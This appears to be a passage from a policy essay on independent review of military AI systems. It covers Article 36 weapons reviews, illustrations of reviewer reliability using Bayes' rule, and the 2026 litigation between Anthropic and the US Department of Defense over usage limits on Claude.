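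If Luban is right, protecting internal reviewers from pressure would not satisfy every operator who wants a second opinion, because some would want a reviewer from the humanitarian tradition. That reviewer would not be neutral either, since humanitarian lawyers also start from their own assumptions.

### Fair procedure

The psychologist Tom Tyler has long argued that people follow rules largely because they see the authority behind them as legitimate. He finds that they judge legitimacy more by how fairly the authority makes decisions and treats people than by what they get out of it. To test this, he and two colleagues surveyed 210 American soldiers in Iraq and 209 police officers and federal agents for *Armed, and Dangerous (?)* (2007).

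Soldiers, police officers and agents reported how far they followed their organisation's rules, including when nobody was watching. They also rated how legitimate the organisation was, how well its values matched their own, and whether it rewarded good performance and punished misconduct. Legitimacy and shared values generally predicted rule-following better than rewards and punishments did. Respondents who thought their organisation's procedures were fair tended to see it as legitimate, while their pay made no difference to that judgment. The full model accounted for 54% of the variation in rule-following among soldiers, but only 17% among police officers and agents.

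These correlations come from a single questionnaire in which soldiers described their own conduct, so they do not establish that fair treatment causes obedience. The researchers also reached the soldiers through commanders who were willing to take part, and commanders who treat their troops badly may have been less willing.

The procedures studied were the army's own, and the most important part of fairness was whether superiors treated people with dignity and respect. Soldiers with fair commanders may see no need for an outsider. An auditor who never meets the operators cannot treat them with respect, but can offer neutral decisions based on facts, which also mattered to the respondents. Fair procedure is therefore a reason to prefer an outside reviewer only where operators think their own organisation decides unfairly, or where the outsider gives them more chance to be heard.

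### Relief from moral conflict

*Armed, and Dangerous (?)* explains that military training deliberately sets legitimacy against morality. Most people are reluctant to kill, and training helps recruits overcome this by teaching them that the authorities have approved the violence. Soldiers who leave the decision to those authorities may come to see their own moral values as irrelevant to it.

When an order conflicts with a soldier's conscience, an outside standard gives the soldier something besides conscience to appeal to. "The treaty forbids it" is easier to say to a colonel than "I think it's wrong", because the soldier does not have to claim better moral judgment than the colonel. The US Army itself does not always put loyalty first. Its 1999 leadership manual praised a soldier in Vietnam who threatened force to protect civilians from his own comrades.

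Relief from moral conflict can also make people less careful. A soldier who knows that an outside body approved a targeting system may stop asking whether a particular strike is right, much as other soldiers leave that question to their commanders. Of the reasons for preferring an outside check, relief from moral conflict has the least direct evidence. The survey linked rule-following to a match between the soldiers' values and the army's, but it did not measure whether anyone's approval eased a soldier's conscience.

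### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Whatever the operator's reason for wanting an outsider, the outsider also has to be good at telling safe systems from unsafe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a reviewer's approval should change an operator's mind:

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

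The numbers in this example are invented. An operator initially thinks there is an 80% chance that a system is safe. An internal reviewer, who knows the system well but is under pressure to approve it, passes 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 such systems, the reviewer would pass 76 of the 80 safe ones and 12 of the 20 unsafe ones. Since 76 of the 88 approved systems are safe, approval raises the operator's confidence from 80% to about 86%.

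The table compares this reviewer with two outside reviewers. One has full access to the system and passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. The other is just as independent but sees only what the organisation chooses to show, and passes 90% of safe systems and 70% of unsafe ones.

| Reviewer | Safe systems passed (of 80) | Unsafe systems passed (of 20) | Chance of safety after a pass | Chance of safety after a fail |
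|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 76 | 12 | 86% | 33% |
| Outside, full access | 72 | 4 | 95% | 33% |
| Outside, poor access | 72 | 14 | 84% | 57% |

An independent check without access can be less useful than an internal one. The outsider with poor access may be perfectly honest but still approves more unsafe systems than the insider. To do better than the insider, an outsider who passes 90% of safe systems would have to catch at least 9 of the 20 unsafe ones.

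The internal reviewer compares better in the last column, where its fail is as bad a sign as one from the outsider with full access, because a reviewer under pressure to approve seldom refuses without good reason. If the organisation's own testers objected, an operator should take that very seriously, even if an outsider later approves the system.

Operators can also use both checks. If both reviewers pass a system, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that it is safe rises to about 97% with the well-informed outsider and 89% with the poorly informed one. So even a weak outside check can help. It adds less if the outsider relies on the insider's test results, since both may then make the same mistakes.

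### Rival explanations

Operators might also favour outside checks without trusting them. They might want someone to share the blame, be repeating their training, or be giving the answer they think a researcher wants.

Lushenko suggests that international regulation may be useful to "diffuse accountability" for unintended consequences, especially civilian deaths. That differs from wanting protection against a moral crumple zone, because the operator may deserve the blame. Operators who only want to shift blame don't need an accurate reviewer. They should like a lenient reviewer at least as much as a strict one, and should lose interest if they remain personally responsible after the reviewer approves. An experiment could test this by varying the reviewer's strictness and the operator's responsibility separately. One comment in Lushenko's survey is evidence against this explanation. An officer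 wanted precision above 95 percent for "strike systems without a human to hold accountable". Someone trying to avoid blame would be unlikely to object to a lack of accountability, though the officer may have had someone else in mind.

The preference might instead come from professional training, since armies teach soldiers international humanitarian law. If so, support for that law should grow with legal instruction but not extend to unfamiliar institutions. A soldier might trust the Geneva Conventions and have no opinion of an AI auditor. Engineers at AI companies, who don't receive this training, should not share the preference. Researchers could test this explanation by surveying the same recruits before and after they study the law of war.

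If respondents say they prefer an outside check only because it sounds like the right answer, the preference should shrink when they can conceal their answers, and disappear when the check has a downside for them, such as delaying a system they want by a month. Lushenko notes that leaders set norms that influence whether their subordinates adopt AI, so soldiers may say they trust a system because their commander does. If so, they should ask for outside oversight more often when a university researcher questions them than when an officer does.

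### The case for the chain of command

Superiors have advantages over outsiders. A commander knows the mission, the terrain and how tired the crew is. At an AI company, internal testers can question the people who trained the model, while an outsider has to ask permission. Internal reviewers can also act quickly. Air France Flight 447 hit the ocean four minutes and twenty seconds after its sensors froze, and some decisions in combat leave even less time. An outsider can help prepare for such a moment or investigate it afterward, but can seldom intervene.

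Commanders are also responsible for both kinds of mistake. Their troops may die if an unsafe weapon enters service or if a safe and useful one stays in the warehouse. An outside reviewer is more likely to hear about the first mistake than the second, and so has reason to be too cautious. In the illustration, the outsider with full access rejected eight safe systems, twice as many as the insider.

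The best evidence that internal review improves compliance with the law comes from the legal scholar Laura Dickinson's interviews with American military lawyers. In *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield*, Dickinson (2010) used organisational theory to examine how lawyers embedded with troops can help commanders comply with international law. She found that the lawyers seem most likely to succeed when their organisation has certain features. In another article, *Military Lawyers, Private Contractors*, she argues that improving compliance may sometimes depend less on new treaty provisions or busier international courts than on changing organisations and the norms they teach.

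This is a serious challenge to the idea that operators mainly need outsiders. A lawyer at headquarters can object before a strike, when the objection can still save lives, whereas a court can only act afterwards. But interviews with the lawyers are limited evidence of how much they achieve, because they know which of their objections a commander accepted and much less about decisions nobody brought to them. Comparing similar units with and without a lawyer, or counting civilian deaths before and after legal review became routine, would be more convincing.

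Dickinson's finding also depends on the organisation staying as it is. When Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in 2025, he gave the remaining lawyers a new reason to hesitate before objecting, but international humanitarian law did not change.

Dickinson's findings may not carry over to AI companies because, as she points out, private corporations differ radically in how they are organised. One developer might let its safety team stop a release, while another might only let the team comment on it. An engineer at the first company has less need for an outside check, as long as managers let the safety team keep that power.

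## How does an Article 36 weapons review work, and how independent is it?

An Article 36 review takes place before troops use a new weapon in war, whereas military lawyers in the field advise on operations as they happen. The reviewer works for the state that wants the weapon, so whether an operator has good reason to rely on the result depends on how much freedom and information the reviewer has.

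### The obligation, phrase by phrase

Article 36 is a single sentence, and the treaty does not define its main terms. The ICRC published a guide to the reviews in 2006. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines how the sentence applies to AI.

The duty to review starts with the "study" of a possible new weapon and continues while the state develops it, buys it or brings it into service. Study begins when a state, or a company or university working for it, starts to examine an idea for a weapon. A review at this stage can be brief, but should become more thorough as development continues. A state that buys a weapon abroad must review it even if the seller's government has already done so.

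The review covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A weapon is an instrument for attacking people or objects. A means of warfare is non-weapon equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as a targeting sensor. A method is a general way of using weapons, such as bombing from high altitude or sending swarms of drones. In Buchan's view, an existing weapon counts as new if the state changes it materially.

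The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Few weapons are illegal in every circumstance. An incendiary weapon, for example, may cause unnecessary suffering if soldiers use it against people, but not if they use it against an empty vehicle. The reviewer has to identify the circumstances in which using the weapon would be illegal, but only for its normal or expected use. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) explains that a state need not foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon.

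Finally, the reviewer must apply the Protocol and "any other rule of international law" that binds the state. States have joined different treaties and read the same treaty differently, so two honest reviewers can disagree about the same weapon. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) gives this as the reason for reviewing equipment that an ally already uses. Some states have also narrowed the duty. Britain and Germany declared when they ratified the Protocol that its new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons.

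### Why states review their own weapons

Government experts who met before the Protocol's negotiations in the 1970s worried about lasers, microwaves and "the automation of the battlefield". Some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but Goussac and Liivoja report in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that the proposal did not win widespread support and the negotiators settled on national reviews.

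Secrecy was probably one reason, since a reviewer has to know what a weapon can do and where it fails. Unless states had shown the international body their test results, its approval would have meant less than an insider's, like that of the poorly informed outsider in the earlier illustration.

The compromise left governments with much freedom. Boulanin describes the reviews as national procedures "beyond any kind of international oversight", with no established standards for conducting them. No inspector checks whether or how well a state has reviewed a weapon, and most states keep the results secret.

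### How many states comply

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries worldwide are known to conduct reviews. Buchan takes the second figure from a 2019 article, so it may be out of date, and some states may conduct reviews without saying so. Even if the number had doubled since 2019, more than three-quarters of the parties would have no known review procedure.

Some governments are trying to improve weapons reviews. Australia convened expert meetings on reviews of autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, with voluntary participation. The report of the third meeting, *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), summarises officials' presentations on their national practices.

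The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it has reviewed weapons since 1974, three years before the treaty existed. It does so under a Defense Department directive and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel is also outside the treaty and conducts reviews. For an American operator, then, the reviewer applies rules from outside the department, but the department itself requires the review and could drop that requirement without asking another state.

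The ICRC argues that every state must review its weapons anyway, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to "ensure respect" for IHL. Buchan largely agrees, but thinks this duty requires only a check against IHL before a weapon reaches the battlefield, not the earlier and broader review that Article 36 demands.

American autonomous weapons can also face a second review, which Wood and Hamilton (2026) distinguish from the legal review in *Winning by the Rules*. In this second review, senior officials check whether the weapon satisfies the department's own policy on autonomy, once before development and again before fielding. An operator who hears that a system was "reviewed" would need to ask which of the two reviews took place.

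### Does a program that recommends targets need a review?

Suppose an army wants to buy a program that combines phone records, drone video and informants' reports, and ranks people and buildings as possible targets. The program cannot fire weapons. Analysts check its recommendations, and an officer decides whether to attack.

Israel has used systems of this kind in Gaza. According to the press reports Buchan cites, Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Human analysts and officers make the later decisions.

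The invented program is not a weapon, so the first doubt is whether Article 36 covers it. Buchan concludes that all three Israeli systems are means of warfare because they inform targeting, even though humans make the final decision. He would exclude software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly lists "software used for processing target data" among the things that require review.

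The American rules are narrower. The Defense Department requires reviews of weapons and weapon systems, and the US Army's definition of a weapon system includes only components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". The program might therefore need a review in Britain but not in the United States, although American commanders have legal advisers who could examine its use.

Goussac and Liivoja would avoid much of this argument by looking at what a system does. If international law regulates one of its functions, lawyers should check whether the system can comply, however the procurement office classifies it. This seems the better approach for operators, who have as much reason to want a check on software that could pick the wrong house as on the missile that would destroy it. It also helps that British lawyers record a "non-review" when they decide that a product falls outside Article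 36, so nobody can later assume that they approved it.

### Who reviews it

Article 36 leaves the choice of reviewer to the state, which can use a standing committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser. In the last case, the reviewer is part of the operator's chain of command. Vestner and Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), suggest that Germany's practice of reviewing cyber tools alongside the planning of operations could be a useful model for AI. Buchan is more doubtful because commanders and their advisers may lack the technical knowledge or the time to question the engineers.

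*SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine countries. It is based on questionnaires sent to the authorities, so it is a good guide to the official procedures but a weaker one to how strict the reviewers are. The table compares four of the countries as of 2017.

| Country | Reviewer | Force of the result | Access to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
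| Netherlands | Defence ministry working group, then a commission chaired by the Chief of Defence | Binding once the Minister of Defence decides | Government employees who need to know |
| Sweden | Independent delegation whose members the government chooses | Advisory | Public may request unclassified documents |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at a defence ministry centre | Formal legal advice | Limited by secrecy |
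| United States | Authorised lawyers in the department that wants the weapon | Legal opinion | Classified |

Sweden's delegation is the most independent from the armed forces, but it cannot stop a weapon. An agency that dislikes its decision can appeal to the government, which can ignore the delegation's opinion. The country's top military officer chairs the Dutch commission, but its decisions bind the whole military, including an operator's superiors. An operator choosing between the two would have to weigh independence against binding authority.

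The British lawyers fall somewhere in between. Their centre is outside the army, navy and air force chains of command, so an army lawyer who finds fault with a new missile does not answer to the generals who want it. But the centre belongs to the defence ministry, and the lawyers are serving officers on tours of about three years, so they may have to consider their next post. The ministry requires a second lawyer to approve each review, which makes it harder to sway a review by pressuring one lawyer, though both work for the same employer.

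### What evidence the reviewer sees

British reviews take place when the Ministry of Defence funds development, when it commits to buying the equipment and when the equipment enters service. Urgent purchases can get an oral review first and a written one later. The reviewing lawyers require all relevant documents, including test results and computer models, and list them in footnotes to their advice. They then send a draft of the advice to the procurement team to confirm that they have understood the technology.

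The Dutch reviewers never accept a manufacturer's word that a weapon is lawful. They can ask the armed forces, the producer or a research institute to run more tests. Sweden's delegation relies on documents from the agency that wants the weapon, but can request more if the tests seem unscientific or unclear.

The supplier of the target-recommendation program would hold much of the evidence. The company knows what data the program was trained on and how often it failed in development, but Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and trade secrets can make it harder to share such information. The army has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can still make access a condition of the sale.

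Even full access might not show reviewers whether a weapon is lawful. Developers often cannot explain why a modern AI model produces a particular answer. If a program distinguishes fighters from civilians well in tests but nobody knows how, Buchan warns, its compliance with the law "may be more luck than judgement". Its training data may be biased or come from another kind of war. An enemy may also deceive the program, for instance by altering a school bus so that the program misclassifies it as a military vehicle.

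A good test result can mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program flags 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of civilians. The supplier tests it on 500 fighters and 500 civilians. It flags 450 fighters and 25 civilians, so about 95% of the people it flags are fighters. The army then runs it on a district of 10,000 adults, of whom 200 are fighters. It flags 180 fighters and 490 civilians. The error rates have not changed, but almost three in four of the people flagged are civilians.

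A lawyer who saw only the 95% figure might approve the program for use in that district. To catch the problem, the lawyer would have to ask how many of the people the program will assess are fighters, and would probably need a statistician to explain why that number matters.

### Which rules apply

The first of three steps in Boulanin's legal test is to ask whether a treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon. No such rule exists for software that recommends targets. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms. In November 2026 its 128 parties again failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)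 attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. A ban on fully autonomous weapons might not have covered the program anyway, because a human officer orders the attack.

In the second step, the reviewer applies IHL's general rules on unnecessary suffering and on distinguishing soldiers from civilians, along with a ban on widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Suffering and environmental damage depend mostly on the bomb, so the reviewer of the program would focus on whether the program can tell military targets from civilian ones. If the program also estimated civilian casualties, the reviewer would have to consider whether officers could rely on those estimates when judging proportionality.

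In the third step, the reviewer considers the Martens Clause, a provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Some lawyers think the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself, which would matter a great deal for machines that select people to kill. Buchan argues that states' practice does not support this, and that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules.

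States also disagree about whether a review should consider human rights law. The program collects phone records from a whole population, so it may interfere with the right to privacy. British and Belgian reviewers consider human rights law where it applies, while American reviewers usually do not. States therefore keep some control over an outside standard by deciding how to interpret it, and a military and its AI supplier can also interpret it differently.

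### Possible outcomes

A reviewer can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions or reject it. The Netherlands uses these categories and has approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. The conditions go into operating instructions or directives from the Chief of Defence, which bind the armed forces.

The Dutch reviewers tell the requesting service early if a negative decision is likely, and the service can then withdraw its request or propose something else. A weapon that would have failed may therefore never be recorded as a rejection, so the number of rejections is a poor measure of how strict the reviewers are.

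In the example, the reviewer could hardly justify unconditional approval of a program that lists mostly civilians in some districts. Rejecting it outright would also be difficult, since officers could use it lawfully to find, say, rocket launchers in open desert. The reviewer would probably approve it with conditions. These might forbid its use in places unlike those in the tests and, before anyone attacks a person on its list, require evidence from a source the program has not used. Buchan suggests similar limits for unpredictable systems, such as purely defensive use or constant human control. If no workable condition is enough, the reviewer should reject the system.

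Conditions should also cover the pace of work. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a formal Article 36 review, and that the greater problem is how forces use the volume of targets these systems generate. If the program in the example recommended 200 targets a day and a proper check took half an hour, the army would need 100 hours of analysts' time every day. With only five analysts, most checks would be rushed or skipped. A reviewer who tested the software but never asked about staffing would miss this problem.

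### When the software changes

A review describes a system at one moment, but AI systems can change every few weeks. British policy requires a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Buchan would require one only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but converting software that defends a network into software that attacks the enemy's would. Vestner and Borgesano draw a similar line between "significant" and "minor" changes, taken from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of the law on cyber operations.

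This line is hard to apply to a model that the army retrains on new data from the battlefield. Small changes in the data can alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly, and as Wood and Hamilton point out, testing one version can take longer than building the next. Australia plans to extend reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole working life. For the example program, the reviewer could fix a set of test cases and a maximum error rate, and require a new legal review whenever an updated version exceeds that rate. That would catch many harmful updates without requiring a legal review of every update, but only if the test cases still resemble conditions in the war.

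The way a system is used can also change without any new code. The American military's Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, but operators experimented with it and later used it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey say such a shift calls for a fresh review. The reviewing lawyers may learn of it late, because it is the operators who know how the system is really used.

Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, where they could spot problems during development. The advisers would help only when a company wanted them to and would have no oversight power. This could save time and improve designs, but it would not give operators an independent check. An adviser who helped shape a product should not also approve it.

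### Telling commanders how to use a system lawfully

Buchan argues that a review should not only approve or reject a weapon but also tell the commander how to use it lawfully. He calls this a "dyadic", or two-party, process. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on both the test results, which the reviewer has seen, and who is near the target, which the commander can see.

He imagines, for example, an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes soldiers from civilians well when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn these results into a checklist for commanders. For Where's Daddy?, which leads attackers to people's homes, he thinks the reviewer should warn of the risk to families and neighbours, require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each strike, and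 tell commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller bomb.

Guidance with written conditions is more useful to an operator than a bare approval. A condition such as "Do not use it where fighters are a small minority of the population" helps an analyst decide whether to trust the program in a particular district tonight, while knowing only that the program is lawful does not. The guidance would also make some bad orders easier to recognise, because an operator can see that an order ignores a written condition without test data or fine judgment. Breaking a condition does not always violate international law, but the operator can ask the superior to explain the breach.

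Written conditions could also protect the operator after an accident by showing what the military already knew about the system's weaknesses. But a reviewer who is reluctant to reject a popular system might approve it with a long list of precautions that nobody can follow under fire, and investigators could then blame the officer who skipped one. Buchan says that guidance would help soldiers avoid individual criminal responsibility, but his argument is legal, and he offers no evidence on how commanders behave when they receive it. A reasonable test would compare units that have a checklist with units that have only an approval, in an exercise with realistic time pressure.

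The guidance also has to reach the people who need it. In the United States, the reviewing lawyer generally cannot attach conditions without others' involvement, and the review is classified. In the Netherlands, conditions become part of the instructions for using the weapon, so troops can follow them without seeing the full review. Other militaries could do the same while keeping the test data secret. Auditors of AI models could also write their findings as conditions of use.

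## Who decides what "lawful use" means when a military and its AI supplier disagree?

A company that supplies an AI system can also set conditions on its use. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, insisted on two such conditions with the US Department of Defense. The Department would accept no limit except the law. If the law is the only limit, an operator's protection depends on who interprets it, and inside the military that person nearly always answers to the president.

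### From the January memorandum to the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department did not regard those terms as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the terms were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

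In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. In a memorandum on January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy, telling officials to write an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), defended the two exceptions on different grounds. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but that today's AI models were not reliable enough to run them. He objected to mass surveillance because he thought the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei was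 asking the Department to give up something he thought might be legal, so a promise of lawful use could not have satisfied him.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He warned that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26 and pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

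### The designation

A supply chain risk designation lets the Department exclude a supplier whose products could endanger its systems, for example through sabotage. Amodei wrote that the government had never applied the label to an American company. Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on March 3.

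Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He objected that Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law, had grown hostile in the press, and claimed an "approval role" in operations. He also noted that Anthropic's leaders had once questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this to press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the capture of Venezuela's president on January 3.

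The "approval role" is the most serious complaint, because a commander can't realistically pause an attack to call a company. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed a similar role at a December meeting, for cases where the Department wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Department, before the designation, that the company did not object to the use an Anthropic executive had questioned. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk, Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here" in an email about a draft contract.

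### OpenAI's agreement and the staff letter

Hours after announcing the designation, Hegseth reached an agreement in principle with OpenAI. OpenAI said its models would not power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans either. Its stated reasons for confidence included the contract's wording, existing law, its own technical safeguards and cloud-only access to the models.

Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, argues that the wording added little. The first clause OpenAI published permits use "for all lawful purposes", and American law does not ban autonomous weapons. A model can steer a drone from a distant data centre, just as a human pilot can from a distance. The writers thought the technical safeguards might work if OpenAI was free to block some lawful uses, but OpenAI had disclosed too little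 for them to judge.

Employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter urging their companies to hold to the same two limits. On March 13, employees of both companies also filed a brief in the federal appeals court in Washington "in their personal capacities", according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The brief supported Anthropic, a competitor, against the Department of War, a new OpenAI customer.

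The signatures are some of the best evidence that people inside AI companies want limits their managers cannot trade away, because signing is an action rather than an answer to a hypothetical question. But the signers volunteered, so their views may not represent those of their colleagues. They were also defending a company's freedom to set limits on its customers, which someone can support without trusting a court or a treaty to set those limits.

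### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Department had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, which stopped the government from enforcing its measures while the case continued. The government appealed on April 2 (Axios, *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling*, 2026), but Lin's final judgment replaced the injunction in August. The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it in September.

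| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Law | Section 3252, a 2010 procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Department, September 25, by 2 to 1 |
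| Position in late November 2026 | Designation set aside | Designation in force, request for a rehearing undecided |

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the narrower law's definition of a risk. The judges in Washington had "no quarrel" with her on that definition, but the 2018 law is broader. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as holding that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

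Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a version of Claude once the Department has installed it. The Washington majority replied that the Department will need new versions, which Anthropic shapes in training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law for deception, not for a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

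Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court probably would. In the meantime, the designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Lin's judgment covers the president's wider ban, so civilian agencies may use Anthropic's products. It is less clear whether the Department has cancelled its own contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Department cancelled them in March, but the government argued before Lin that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

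The judges decided how far the government could go against a supplier that refused its terms. Neither ruling depended on whether mass surveillance or autonomous weapons would be lawful. After about six months of litigation, the rulings would not have helped an operator determine whether a particular use of Claude was legal.

### What the word "lawful" leaves open

International humanitarian law limits attacks with any weapon, but the American rules specific to autonomous weapons are mostly the Department's own policy. The main one is Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Astral Codex Ten notes that the directive does not define "appropriate", the government calls it a flexible term, and the Department can rewrite the directive whenever it likes.

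OpenAI's contract cites the January 2023 version of the directive, which OpenAI said would keep the old standard in force even if the policy changed. One expert doubted this, because another clause permits all lawful purposes. If the Department revised the directive next year to let drones choose their own targets in a defined area, it would consider that use permitted, but OpenAI would consider it forbidden. An operator whose superior said "the lawyers have cleared it" could not tell which reading was right, and might never have seen the contract.

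The way a government defines a term can change what is allowed as much as an amendment can. Astral Codex Ten recounts that when Congress asked whether the National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Department, collected data on millions of Americans, the Director of National Intelligence answered no under oath. The government used "collected" to mean searching the agency's databases, not adding data to them. An AI company whose contract forbade the "collection" of Americans' data might think it had ruled out something the customer was already doing.

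Courts could settle such questions, but they often don't hear them. They have declined to let most challengers to foreign intelligence surveillance sue, so the executive branch's view of its own powers has become the rule in practice.

### Who answers inside the US military

Judge advocates advise soldiers. The Department's general counsel, a civilian whom the president appoints, is above them, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can issue opinions that the whole executive branch follows. All of these lawyers work for the government whose conduct they assess.

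The surveillance programme that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, shows that such lawyers can raise the alarm but may need a legislature to change the law. The Office of Legal Counsel under President George W. Bush advised that he could authorise the mass collection of telephone and internet records without warrants. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over it. The government later put the programme under a statute and a special court, and Congress eventually ended it.

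The lawyers' position has weakened since then. Hegseth dismissed the top Army and Air Force lawyers in February 2025. That September, the Associated Press reported that he had approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges, which would leave fewer to advise commanders.

The January 2026 memorandum then gave the remaining lawyers more to decide. Anthropic's old terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance even if a lawyer thought it legal, whereas under an "any lawful use" contract the lawyer's opinion is the only bar. This does not show that legal advice has become worse. Evidence of that would have to come from the advice itself, such as a fall in the number of strikes that lawyers object to, and the Department does not release such records.

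### AI in the war with Iran

The appeals court's April order cited "an active military conflict" while the United States was at war with Iran in what it called Operation Epic Fury. The military confirmed using AI in the war and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. "Advanced AI tools" could mean anything from translation software to a program that ranks targets. Human review could also vary widely under the military's description, since an officer with thirty seconds to check each recommendation still makes the final decision.

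A strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, during the war. The military used AI somewhere in the campaign, but its use in this strike is only an allegation. To establish that software chose the school, an investigator would need to know whose weapon hit the building, how the building got onto a target list, and whether a program put it there or failed to flag it as a school. Forces can also hit a school because a database is out of date, a weapon misses or somebody types the wrong coordinates. The military's general statement about AI tools does not show which of these explanations is correct.

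The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts to Claude, so the company could not have checked whether anyone had asked Claude about a given building. The records that would show this belong to the Department, and an outside investigator would need its permission or a legal power to obtain them.

### The case for elected governments

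Anthropic accepts the principle behind the Department's position. Amodei wrote that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Voters can remove a president who uses force badly, but not a company's chief executive or a foreign inspector.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the classic account of civilian control in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under what he called objective control, officers have wide independence in professional military matters, and in return they stay out of politics and obey the civilian government. Under subjective control, civilian groups compete to make the armed forces serve their own interests. A company that uses its products to impose its values on the military, even good values, looks more like an example of subjective control.

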